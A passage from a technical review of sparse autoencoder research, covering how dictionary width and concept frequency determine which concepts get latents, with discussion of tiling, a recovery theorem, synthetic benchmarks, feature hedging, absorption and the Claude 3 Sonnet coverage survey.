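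Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until there were dozens. They worry that a frequent concept of this kind could use latents that would otherwise represent rare ones, because a tiny improvement on a very common concept can lower the loss more than perfect reconstruction of a very rare one.

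To find out when this happens, they assume that the loss for every concept falls as a power of its number of latents:

L(n) = n^(−β)

At the best division, one more latent would save equally much wherever it went. The saving for concept i is β·p_i·n_i^(−β−1), and setting this equal for all concepts gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−s/(1+β))

If s/(1+β) is greater than 1, or equivalently

β < s − 1

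these shares add up to a finite total even for an unlimited list of concepts. The most frequent concepts then keep a fixed fraction of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/s). With s = 1.5 and β = 0.1, for example, the most frequent concept gets about 30% of all latents, and a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about 5.4 times as many concepts. If β is greater than s − 1, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the number of latents, and tiling does little harm.

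A single tiled concept can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation with s = 1.5 in which only the most frequent concept could be tiled and all the others were on-off. When β was much smaller than 0.5, 97 million of the 100 million latents went to the tiled concept, and the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

That is close to the worst possible result at this width. The last latent on the tiled concept reduces the loss by β·n^(−β−1), and the latent for the last on-off concept reduces it by i^(−1.5), both measured relative to the most frequent concept. Setting these equal shows that at least about 2.9 million concepts get a latent, whatever the value of β. The minimum is near β = 0.05, where doubling the latents on the tiled concept reduces its loss by only 3.4%. If each doubling reduced the loss by much less than this, more of the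 latents would go to rare concepts.

### Whether real concepts are tiled

The simulation assumes that the loss on a concept keeps falling as it gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training small autoencoders on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss fell slowly, with β about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. Such a slow, sustained decline meets the conditions for severe tiling. The decline has to stop eventually, because a point of strength 1 always incurs a penalty of nearly λ.

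When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because concepts in language models vary in intensity. They say it is probably the strongest argument that tiling is not a serious problem.

The encoder's simplicity is a likely explanation. A latent picks out a short stretch of a circle by firing only when the dot product of the input with the latent's direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction when the input has strength 0.5, but within 77 degrees when the strength is 2, so it cannot be selective at both strengths.

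They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries. Latents that tile one small region should have nearly identical directions, but only between 10 and 100 latents in some dictionaries had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary where they examined these pairs, the neighbour was always dead. An autoencoder for an image model had many more near-identical pairs, although those could be plain duplicates.

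Later results from a language model were less reassuring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B and studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour, the day of the week and the year. For each concept, they chose the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the concept's variation the chosen latents could reproduce. The score kept rising well after the number of chosen latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupies.

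Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern dilution. Many latents respond to overlapping parts of the concept's range. When the concept was calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the final digit, which fired on years ten apart, and others for the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the study, describes one latent at the cold end of the temperature range that responds to cold weather and its effects, and another at the hot end that responds to extreme heat.

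This is evidence against the idea that real concepts need only two latents per dimension, but it does not show that tiling uses up much of the budget. A concept that gets 30 latents instead of 4 wastes 26, which is negligible in a dictionary of 65,000 unless thousands of concepts do the same. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how many rare concepts lost a latent as a result. They also found, on artificial shapes, that changing only the number of active latents (L0) moved a dictionary from separate latents for separate regions to a compact shared set, and then to dilution. The apparent waste of width may therefore depend on L0.

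### Why the exponents remain uncertain

Whether tiling is harmful depends on s and β, and Michaud and colleagues do not claim to know either for a real model. In an appendix, they try to estimate s from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They sort the latents by frequency and measure how steeply frequency falls between ranks 100 and 10,000, finding a slope of −0.74 for the dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

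The paper says that these slopes would imply α of about 0.5 to 0.7, or s of about 1.5 to 1.7. This seems to be a mistake, which remains in the second version, dated 4 September 2025. The paper's formula makes frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a slope of −0.74 means that 1 + α = 0.74 and α is negative. In terms of s, the measured values are 0.57 and 0.74.

Harmful tiling requires β < s − 1, which no positive β can satisfy when s is below 1. Taken at face value, the corrected slopes would therefore rule out harmful tiling in this model, but they would make the ordinary shortage of latents much worse. With s = 0.7 and 100 million concepts, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would miss about 93% of occurrences, compared with 0.6% at s = 1.5.

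Neither conclusion is reliable, because the frequencies of latents aren't the frequencies of concepts. Michaud and colleagues point out that latents that combine or tile concepts distort the curve. Tiling replaces one frequent latent with many rarer ones, which could flatten the curve, so a low slope is weak evidence against tiling.

The rate at which reconstruction improves with width can be used to estimate s only when tiling doesn't dominate. With on-off concepts, the loss from missing concepts falls as N^(−(s−1)), so its slope on a log-log plot gives s. When tiling dominates, the loss falls as N^(−β), and the slope depends on the shape of the common concepts instead.

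In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found evidence that shape affects the slope in practice. They fitted curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of extra width varied from layer to layer, and geometric measurements of the activations predicted this variation better than the layer's depth did. In a separate experiment with 150 artificial shapes, the number of dimensions governed how quickly reconstruction improved with width, and curvature governed the error left at the largest width.

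These results make it risky to infer s from a loss curve. But different layers may represent different concepts with different frequencies, so geometry may not be the whole explanation. At most layers, Zaher and colleagues had only two dictionary widths, so they could fit a line but not check whether the relationship is a power law.

### The recovery theorem

The allocation model assumes that each latent serves one concept, which would be more convincing if it were derived from the loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that a large literature covers when algorithms can recover the true factors behind sparse data, but theorists lack a clear account of why a sparse autoencoder extracts some concepts and not others.

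Peng and colleagues give a partial answer in their recovery theorem, whose proof they checked in the computer language Lean. It says that a dictionary with too few latents still learns the most frequent concepts individually, instead of filling up with mixtures. The theorem applies to on-average good dictionaries under these conditions:

- Every activation is an exact sum of K concept directions, each with a positive strength.
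- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling itself out.
- Whenever one concept is present, any other given concept is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The strengths of the concepts present vary freely between 0 and 1, so that no two always keep the same ratio.
- The learned dictionary has N latents, uses at most K at a time and also avoids near-cancellation. Its average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest that such a dictionary can achieve.

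Let T(N) be the combined frequency of all concepts beyond rank N. The theorem says that the dictionary recovers every concept i for which

p_i ≥ C·T(N)

The constant C does not depend on the number of latents or the total number of concepts. Recovering a concept means that some latent points in almost the same direction as the concept and, with a suitable threshold, fires on almost the same inputs. A stricter definition of "almost" requires a larger C.

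The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps the N most frequent concepts and drops the rest. Its error is at most K·T(N), so the learned dictionary's error can't exceed a constant times this bound. If concept i is frequent enough compared with T(N), the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most combinations that include it.

The difficult step is to show that, for each accurately reconstructed combination of K concepts, a single set of K latents spans almost the same subspace as the concepts. The dictionary could instead use a different set of latents for each small region of the subspace. The condition on cancellation limits this by requiring nearby activations to have similar latent activations. Peng and colleagues find a point where one latent is clearly active, restrict the search to a small region around it where that latent stays active, and then look for a second latent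 within that region. After K rounds, they have a region where the same K latents are always active.

The next step in the proof is to compare combinations that share one concept. "French and tennis" and "French and cooking" share only French, and the matching sets of latents can share only one latent, which must point almost exactly in the French direction. The theorem needs every other concept to be absent some of the time because, if French never appeared without tennis, no comparison could separate the two.

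The guarantee is weak. For a power law with s greater than 1, T(N) is proportional to N^(−(s−1)), so the number of concepts that the theorem covers grows as

N^(1 − 1/s)

For N = 131,072 and s = 1.5, the theorem guarantees about 50 concepts (the cube root of 131,072), up to a constant, whereas the allocation model gives each of the 131,072 latents a separate concept. If s is below 1, the combined frequency of the rare concepts grows without limit as their number increases, and the theorem eventually guarantees nothing.

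The constant C weakens the guarantee further. Working through the published proof gives a C above 10¹⁹ even with two concepts per input, and above 10^3,000 with 32. With two concepts per input and s = 1.5, it would take about 10⁴⁰ latents to guarantee one concept. No practical dictionary comes near the size at which the proof guarantees anything, so the theorem's value lies in its qualitative claim. Peng and colleagues describe the guarantees as "fairly weak", and in their simulations a much larger share of concepts was recoverable than the theorem guarantees.

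Closing the gap would take more than a tighter proof, because the theorem covers any dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best, and such a dictionary can miss a fairly frequent concept. At s = 1.5, the concept at rank 32 is about as frequent as all the concepts beyond rank 131,072 combined. If concepts are equally strong and at right angles, a dictionary could drop the rank-32 concept and only about double its error. To guarantee that a dictionary learns many more concepts, the theorem would have to assume that its error is much closer to the best, or use some fact about how training finds the dictionary.

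Peng and colleagues also prove a version for families in which a parent concept is present whenever one of two children is, as "pet" is with "dog" or "cat". Under similar conditions, the dictionary correctly identifies when the parent and each child are active if the family is frequent enough compared with those beyond rank N/3. The learned directions for "dog" and "cat" may still contain some of the "pet" direction, because adding it can leave the reconstruction unchanged.

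In both versions, frequency is measured in the training text, so dictionaries trained on web text and medical text should share the concepts that are frequent in both, while their other latents can differ. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for recovery. A concept that doesn't meet it may still get a latent, so the theorem does not prove the other half of O'Neill and colleagues' claim, that rare concepts get no latent.

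## Experiments on artificial data with known concepts

With artificial data, researchers can count how many concepts a sparse autoencoder has missed, which they can't do for a real language model. The experimenter chooses a set of directions, called true features, and decides how often and how strongly each one appears. To make an artificial activation vector, a program randomly picks which features are present and adds up their directions, each multiplied by its strength. The experimenter trains a sparse autoencoder on many such vectors, without giving it the true features, and then compares its latents with those features.

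Researchers can compare latents with the known features by direction or by firing. A dictionary recovers a feature's direction if one of its latents has a high cosine similarity with the feature. A latent matches a feature's firing if it is active on the samples where the feature is present. The usual score for firing is F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present) into one number between 0 and 1.

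With artificial data, researchers can also give a dictionary as many latents as there are features. If it still misses most of the features, a shortage of latents can't be the reason.

### A latent for every feature

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and dictionaries that also had 3,200 latents. The features pointed in random directions and appeared independently. Their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A sample contained about 20 features on average, and the dictionaries' target L0 was also 20.

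The experiment compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some samples can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

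Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency than the others, but missed some of the most frequent ones. Under the allocation rule, each added latent goes to the next most frequent concept, so 3,200 latents should have been enough for every feature. Sparse autoencoders can therefore be biased toward frequent features even when they have enough latents.

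The range of feature frequencies gives a rough idea of where recovery stopped. If a dictionary recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of features, the rarest of them would appear in about 1 in 35 samples. For TopK, which recovered 43%, the rarest would appear in about 1 in 1,100. The real cut-offs were less sharp, but three of the designs must have missed many features that appeared in 1 in 100 samples. A million samples would contain 10,000 examples of each, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain why they were missed.

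The rarity of some features could explain some of what TopK missed. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many samples they used in this test. With 1 million, the rarest feature would have appeared about three times, and a third of the features, those rarer than 1 in 10,000, would have appeared fewer than 100 times each. With 500 million, the number of tokens they used for dictionaries on real language models, the rarest would have appeared about 1,600 times.

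Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which every feature appeared in 1 in 160 samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Uneven frequencies therefore made TopK miss more than half of the features but helped the other three designs, presumably by making a couple of hundred features common enough to learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

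These results also show that variance explained is a poor measure of coverage. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. Yet the dictionaries that recovered 8% of the features explained as much variance as the one that recovered 43%, so they must have reconstructed much of the data with latents that don't correspond to any single feature.

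The test is unusually crowded, which makes that easier. In 100 dimensions, a typical feature's closest neighbour among the other 3,199 has a cosine of about 0.36, compared with 0.15 for the closest neighbours in Gemma-sized spaces with a billion features. Garg and colleagues' rule for the number of dimensions that a non-linear readout needs, k·log(m/k), gives

20 × ln(3,200 / 20) ≈ 101

which leaves no margin, although the rule ignores constant factors. TopK's 99.9% shows that an autoencoder can still learn the directions under these conditions when the features are equally frequent. The low figures for the other designs may not carry over to roomier spaces.

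The recovery theorem does not predict a better result here, because it only applies to dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. These dictionaries left 29% of the variance unexplained in data that the true features could reproduce much more accurately, so training had not come close to the best dictionary. If it had, the theorem would have covered every feature, since no features lie beyond rank N when there are as many latents as features.

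In Peng and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries did better than the theorem guarantees, which is more encouraging than the result of Korznikov and colleagues' test. The difference fits the idea that recovery depends heavily on how well training goes. Peng and colleagues also found that choosing a suitable L0 is important, although it doesn't have to be exact.

### Better training on the same data

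In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that training is at fault. They created 16 kinds of artificial data in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and a frequency exponent s of 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. An exponent of 0 makes all features equally frequent. Each sample contained about 60 features, and every dictionary had one latent per feature. For each kind of data, they generated 1 million samples and trained on each sample five times.

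The score is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, after pairing each latent with a different feature to get the best overall match. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one would score a little over 0.1 at these sizes. The table gives the scores for TopK and for the standard ReLU design with an L1 penalty.

| Frequency exponent s | ReLU, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features | TopK, 3,072 features | TopK, 12,288 features |
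|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 features, a longer tail lowered the score for both designs, but with 12,288 it raised TopK's score from near chance to 0.36. The three weaker designs in Korznikov and colleagues' test showed a similar pattern. When training is going badly, making some features very common at least lets the dictionary learn those. The scores are averages over all features, so they don't directly show which ones the dictionary missed.

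Choi and colleagues then tested their own method, ConSDL. An ordinary sparse autoencoder calculates all its activations in one pass through the encoder, and these can be poor estimates even when the dictionary is good. Training then adjusts the dictionary to suit the poor estimates. ConSDL has no encoder. For each sample, it does the following:

1. It searches for the few activations that best reconstruct the sample with the current dictionary, improving them over 30 rounds of calculation.
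2. It keeps the same latents active but recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small.
3. It updates the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, with an extra penalty if two latents active on the same sample point in similar directions.

ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. In the hardest one, with 12,288 features and s = 1, the rarest feature appeared in only about 490 of the million samples. ReLU and TopK scored 0.17 and 0.36 on the same data with the same number of latents. They had enough latents and examples, so their low scores must have come from how they were set up and trained. ConSDL may still have missed a few rare features, but its average score would not be close to 1 if it had missed thousands.

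ConSDL benefits from calculating better activations throughout training. Choi and colleagues also tried improving the activations only after training, leaving the dictionary unchanged. For the ReLU dictionary with 3,072 equally frequent features, this raised variance explained from 0.66 to 0.89. The directions were already nearly perfect, so almost all of the original shortfall had come from the encoder. For the TopK dictionary with 12,288 equally frequent features, variance explained rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, because most of the directions were wrong.

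Choi and colleagues did not test ConSDL on artificial data with more features than latents. Their results show that a better method can find rare features when it has enough latents, but not which features it would drop if it had too few.

### Four features for every latent

The SynthSAEBench benchmark contains 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created it, recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for language models also have too few latents. If each latent stands for one feature, a dictionary of this size can cover at most 25% of the features.

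The data are also more realistic in some ways. About two thirds of the features belong to family trees, where a feature can appear only if its parent does and siblings never appear together. For example, a breed of dog implies "dog" and excludes other breeds. The features also have weak random correlations with one another. Individual features appear in anywhere from 0.05% to 40% of samples, and a sample contains 34 features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each dictionary on 200 million samples. Even the rarest feature appeared about 100,000 times, so a lack of examples is not a plausible cause of poor results.

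Of the five designs tested at several values of L0, Matryoshka performed best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Raising L0 generally made latents fire on more of the samples they should fire on, but also on more of those they shouldn't.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here on samples labelled as containing the feature or not. The probes averaged 0.974, which shows that a linear method could read the features from the activations. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each probe used its best threshold, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probes also had labels, which a sparse autoencoder never has.

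The F1 score is an average over latents, each matched with the feature it fits best. Features without a latent don't lower the score, so an F1 of 0.88 does not mean that the dictionary found 88% of the features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) constructs an ideal dictionary from the 4,096 most frequent features. It scores a perfect 1 for both directions and firing, although it omits 12,288 features.

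In the same study, Chanin assumes that real dictionaries of this width learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The allocation rule makes this assumption reasonable, at least if the features are about equally strong. But the overall scores don't test it, since a dictionary could score well by accurately learning a different quarter of the features. Because the scores measure only the quality of the latents, they also don't test O'Neill and colleagues' claim about which concepts have one.

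It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.88 and 1 comes from the shortage of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that training rewards a narrow dictionary for mixing features together. They varied the number of dimensions, the correlations, the frequencies, the spread of strengths and the depth of the family trees, but not the number of latents. The effect of width is therefore an inference, which could be tested by training dictionaries of, say, 8,192 and 16,384 latents on the same data.

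Differences in training can affect the results a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with settings from their own test, Matryoshka came last, with an average cosine of 0.38 between a true feature and its closest latent, compared with 0.83 for TopK with k set to 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on both directions and firing, but they had changed its training to revive more dead latents. The two teams also scored directions differently, so neither ranking reliably shows which design works best when there are too few latents.

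### Hedging

A dictionary that is too narrow can drop some concepts and distort the ones it keeps. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) called one form of this distortion "feature hedging". In feature hedging, the latent for one concept also represents part of a second concept that often appears with the first but has no latent of its own.

Suppose a model represents salt and pepper with two directions at right angles, both with strength 1. Out of every 100 tokens that involve at least one of them, 60 involve only salt, 30 involve both and 10 involve only pepper. The dictionary has room for one latent. For simplicity, we ignore the sparsity penalty.

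If the latent points exactly in the salt direction, it reproduces salt on 90 tokens and never reproduces pepper. Salt appears 90 times and pepper 40 times, so the total squared strength is 130, and the latent captures 90 of it, or 69%. Now tilt the latent towards pepper by an angle θ. On a token with only salt, it captures cos²θ. On a token with only pepper, it captures sin²θ. On a token with both, it captures (cos θ + sin θ)². The total is

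60·cos²θ + 10·sin²θ + 30·(cos θ + sin θ)²

This is largest at θ ≈ 25 degrees, where the latent captures about 104 of the 130, or 80%. The best single direction is therefore about 0.91 parts salt and 0.42 parts pepper. Its activation is 0.91 for salt alone, 0.42 for pepper alone and 1.33 for both. Someone reading its strongest examples would see mostly salt and pepper together, and might reasonably label it "seasoning".

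The mixture depends on the two concepts appearing together. If salt and pepper kept the same frequencies but never shared a token, the expression would become 90·cos²θ + 40·sin²θ, which is largest at θ = 0, so the best latent would represent only salt. When concepts are rare and independent, chance overlaps tilt the latent by less than a degree.

In this example, adding a second latent solves the problem if L0 is high enough for both latents to fire at once. The dictionary can then use one latent for salt and one for pepper, and reconstruct every token exactly. If L0 is too low, training again favors merging the two.

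As the allocation rule predicts, the latent goes to salt, which is more frequent than pepper, but it no longer represents salt alone. In a dictionary with far more missing concepts than latents, each latent could pick up small parts of many concepts that tend to occur with its own. The model behind the allocation rule excludes this by assuming that each latent represents only one concept.

SynthSAEBench offers some evidence of hedging. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations between features, most designs explained more of the variance, while F1 fell slightly. Hedging should produce both changes, since mixing correlated features improves reconstruction but makes the latents less accurate. The effect was small, and the scores for directions showed no clear trend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think crowding and the family trees probably had more influence than the correlations.

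### Absorption

A dictionary's latent for a general concept can also fail to fire on some of the concept's clearest examples. This is called absorption, after the study *A is for absorption* by Chanin and colleagues. It happens when a specific concept always implies a general one, and the specific concept's latent fires in place of the general latent.

Take "dog" and "golden retriever", again at right angles and with strength 1. Every token about a golden retriever contains both. Suppose that the dictionary has two latents, so there is no shortage. It can reconstruct the tokens perfectly in at least two ways:

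- **Separate latents.** One latent points in the "dog" direction and fires for all dogs. The other points in the "golden retriever" direction. A token about a golden retriever activates both.
- **Absorption.** The first latent still points in the "dog" direction but stays silent for golden retrievers. The second points halfway between the two directions and fires alone for golden retrievers.

Absorption uses fewer active latents and, like the mixed latents in the pet example, less total activation, so both an L1 penalty and a limit on active latents favour it. If 10% of dog tokens are about golden retrievers, the "dog" latent misses that 10%. If several breeds have their own latents and together make up half of all dog tokens, the "dog" latent misses half and represents only dogs outside those breeds.

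Peng and colleagues give an identity that covers both cases. Let z_d and z_g be the strengths of "dog" and "golden retriever" on a token, and a_d and a_g their directions. For any number c,

z_d·a_d + z_g·a_g = (z_d + c·z_g)·a_d + z_g·(a_g − c·a_d)

Setting c = 0 gives separate latents. Setting c = −1 gives absorption, because the second latent's direction becomes a_g + a_d and the first latent's activation becomes z_d − z_g, which is zero when the strengths are equal. Activations can't be negative, so this complete absorption works only if "golden retriever" is never stronger than "dog". Peng and colleagues assume that the specific concept can be the stronger one. Under that assumption, no negative c works on every token, so the general latent keeps firing. Their theorem for families therefore depends on an assumption that may not hold in real models.

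Absorption can make the two ways of scoring a dictionary disagree. The "golden retriever" latent fires on exactly the right tokens, so its F1 is 1, but its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one, so it fails a threshold of 0.8. The "dog" latent's direction matches the true one exactly, but the latent doesn't fire on some of the tokens it should. A recovery rate based on directions can therefore exclude latents that would work perfectly as detectors.

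Adding latents can fix hedging, but it can also make absorption possible by giving specific concepts their own latents, much as adding a second latent removed the general one in the pet example. The pressure to use few latents at once causes absorption, so a faulty latent is not always evidence that the budget is too small.

### Limits of artificial data

Experimenters choose the frequencies, correlations and geometry of artificial data, so experiments on it can't tell us what those are in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of crowding. They also warn that real activations may have important properties that no one has thought to include.

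For the question of rare concepts, the most serious gap in these experiments is that their features are too common. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench appears in 1 in 2,000 samples, only about 2.6 times rarer than Arabic script in the text Bricken and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues' rarest feature is about as common. Korznikov and colleagues include features as rare as 1 in 316,000, but a particular San Francisco coffee shop may appear on fewer than one token in a billion. None of these experiments tests whether a dictionary with enough latents and training text would learn a concept that rare.

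The 43% recovered by TopK also depends on the shape of the frequency curve, as much as on TopK itself. Korznikov and colleagues give each tenfold range of frequency the same number of features. A power law with s = 1.5 gives each tenfold range about 4.6 times as many features as the range above it, so a much larger share of its features are rare. With the same cut-off of about 1 in 1,100, TopK would recover a lower percentage on such a curve.

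Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty. They argue that a design that fails on data made of sparse sums of directions has little chance of working on a real model, whose activations may not even have that structure. This is reasonable for general weaknesses, such as an encoder that fires inaccurately, but less convincing for exact recovery rates, because real data could be easier in other ways. Artificial features usually have random directions, whereas a trained network can arrange its features to reduce interference, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did by placing them in pairs and pentagons. A model might also give concepts that often appear together directions that are further apart than random ones.

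TopK was clearly the best design in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, but it had no such advantage on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. Versions of TopK whose latents had to stay at or near their random starting directions did nearly as well on standard benchmarks as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified set-up.

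ConSDL also appeared to do less well on real models, although their true features are unknown, so recovery can't be measured directly. Choi and colleagues instead trained it several times from different random starting points on two language models and two image models, and checked whether the runs learned the same latents. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.84, which was better than the other designs but short of ConSDL's near-perfect recovery on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts or more uneven frequencies than their artificial data, or may not be sparse sums of directions.

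## Surveys of which concepts trained dictionaries contain

For a real language model, researchers can measure coverage only on chosen lists of concepts, such as London's boroughs or the chemical elements. Templeton and colleagues did this for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Their survey is the best direct evidence that common concepts have latents and rare ones often don't. It is weaker evidence that rare concepts are missing because there are too few latents, partly because two dictionaries of the same width, trained on the same text, can contain quite different latents.

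### The Claude 3 Sonnet survey

To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for Richard Feynman, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each one responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation gave Feynman, or something narrower, as the most important part of what the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

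By this test, the dictionary with 34 million latents covered about 60% of London's 32 boroughs. Claude could list all 32 and name dozens of streets in many areas.

Templeton and colleagues then tested four longer lists of 100 to 200 items each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose items with unambiguous one-word names, including both very common and very rare ones. They measured frequency by counting how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

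Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The other three lists showed the same pattern. Wider dictionaries covered rarer names, and the frequency a name needed to have a latent was similar across all four lists.

Everything on the lists is specific, so the pattern supports the claim about frequent concepts but not the one about generic concepts.

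### The frequency threshold

For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent. It was always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

| Width | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.6 million | 1 in 2.6 million tokens |
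| 34 million | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The widest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold frequency was about 1 / 12,000,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. A name that appears about once in 12 million tokens, or once in roughly a hundred novels, had about an even chance of having a latent. If all 34 million latents had been alive and the rule still held, the threshold would have been almost three times lower.

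Coverage rose gradually around the threshold, in an S-shaped curve. The curve was nearly the same for all three dictionaries once frequency was measured relative to the number of alive latents. The simplest allocation model predicts a sharp cut-off instead. Differences in how strongly Claude represents each concept, and in how much the concept's direction overlaps with existing latents, could explain the gradual rise.

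The rule also fits Bricken and colleagues' much smaller dictionary of 4,096 latents, which covered Arabic script, a concept that appears about five times per 4,096 tokens. If the rule holds at these smaller widths, a dictionary needs roughly 100,000 alive latents to cover a medical term that appears on 1 in 100,000 tokens.

The threshold gives another estimate of the frequency exponent s. If a dictionary gives one latent to each of its N most frequent concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to N^(−s). The measured threshold was roughly proportional to 1/N, which would make s about 1. The widest dictionary had about 11 times as many alive latents as the narrowest, and its threshold was about 11 times lower. At s = 1.5, it would have been almost 40 times lower. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, which says that the nth most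 common word is roughly 1/n as frequent as the most common one.

An exponent of 1 would make the shortage of latents serious. If Claude had 1.3 billion concepts, as Olah's rough estimate suggests, a dictionary with 12 million alive latents would miss about 22% of concept occurrences, and one with 16,384 would miss about half. But the survey used only one-word names, and concepts such as irony may follow a different curve.

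Templeton and colleagues conclude that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. They add that if each concept takes a fixed number of examples to learn, training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Koriagin and colleagues later found roughly this relationship when they measured how much text dictionaries of different widths could use.

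### Other explanations for the missing names

Too few latents may not be the only reason rare names were missing. Claude may represent a rarely mentioned element only weakly, and a weakly represented concept could lack a latent even if the dictionary's training text mentioned it often. Templeton and colleagues could not separate this effect from the effect of rarity in the dictionaries' training text, because that text was very similar to Claude's own and names that were rare in one were rare in the other.

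The wider dictionaries may also have been trained on more examples. Templeton and colleagues chose the widest dictionary's training length to minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute, and in their scaling experiments the best use of extra compute was to increase both width and training time. The survey therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of latents.

The alive count for the widest dictionary is also uncertain. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has about a 43% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. They could therefore have wrongly counted some latents for concepts near the threshold as dead. The two narrower dictionaries have much higher thresholds, so this hardly affects them.

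Searching for names is also a crude way to measure concept frequency. A search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. Searches also miss text that describes a concept without naming it or that is in another language, although latents can respond to both. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. These errors make the exact threshold uncertain, but they should matter less for the comparison between dictionary widths, because it used the same counts for every dictionary.

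A dictionary may express a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives evidence that such combinations matter. It tests whether 15 concepts, including object types in photographs and star ratings in reviews, are easier to identify with one latent or with several firing together. In ReLU dictionaries, several latents worked better for 13 of the 15. But when TopK dictionaries were also considered, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the concepts.

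No one seems to have directly repeated the Claude survey on a newer language model. The closest recent work concerns image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with the labels on a set of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the dictionary had no latent for that trait. The study attributes this to too few examples, a problem that extra latents would not fix.

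In the same study, even an untrained dictionary got higher matching scores as its width increased, because with more random latents, one is more likely to fit a concept by chance. Researchers should therefore compare trained dictionaries with untrained ones of the same width before concluding that wider dictionaries have learned more.

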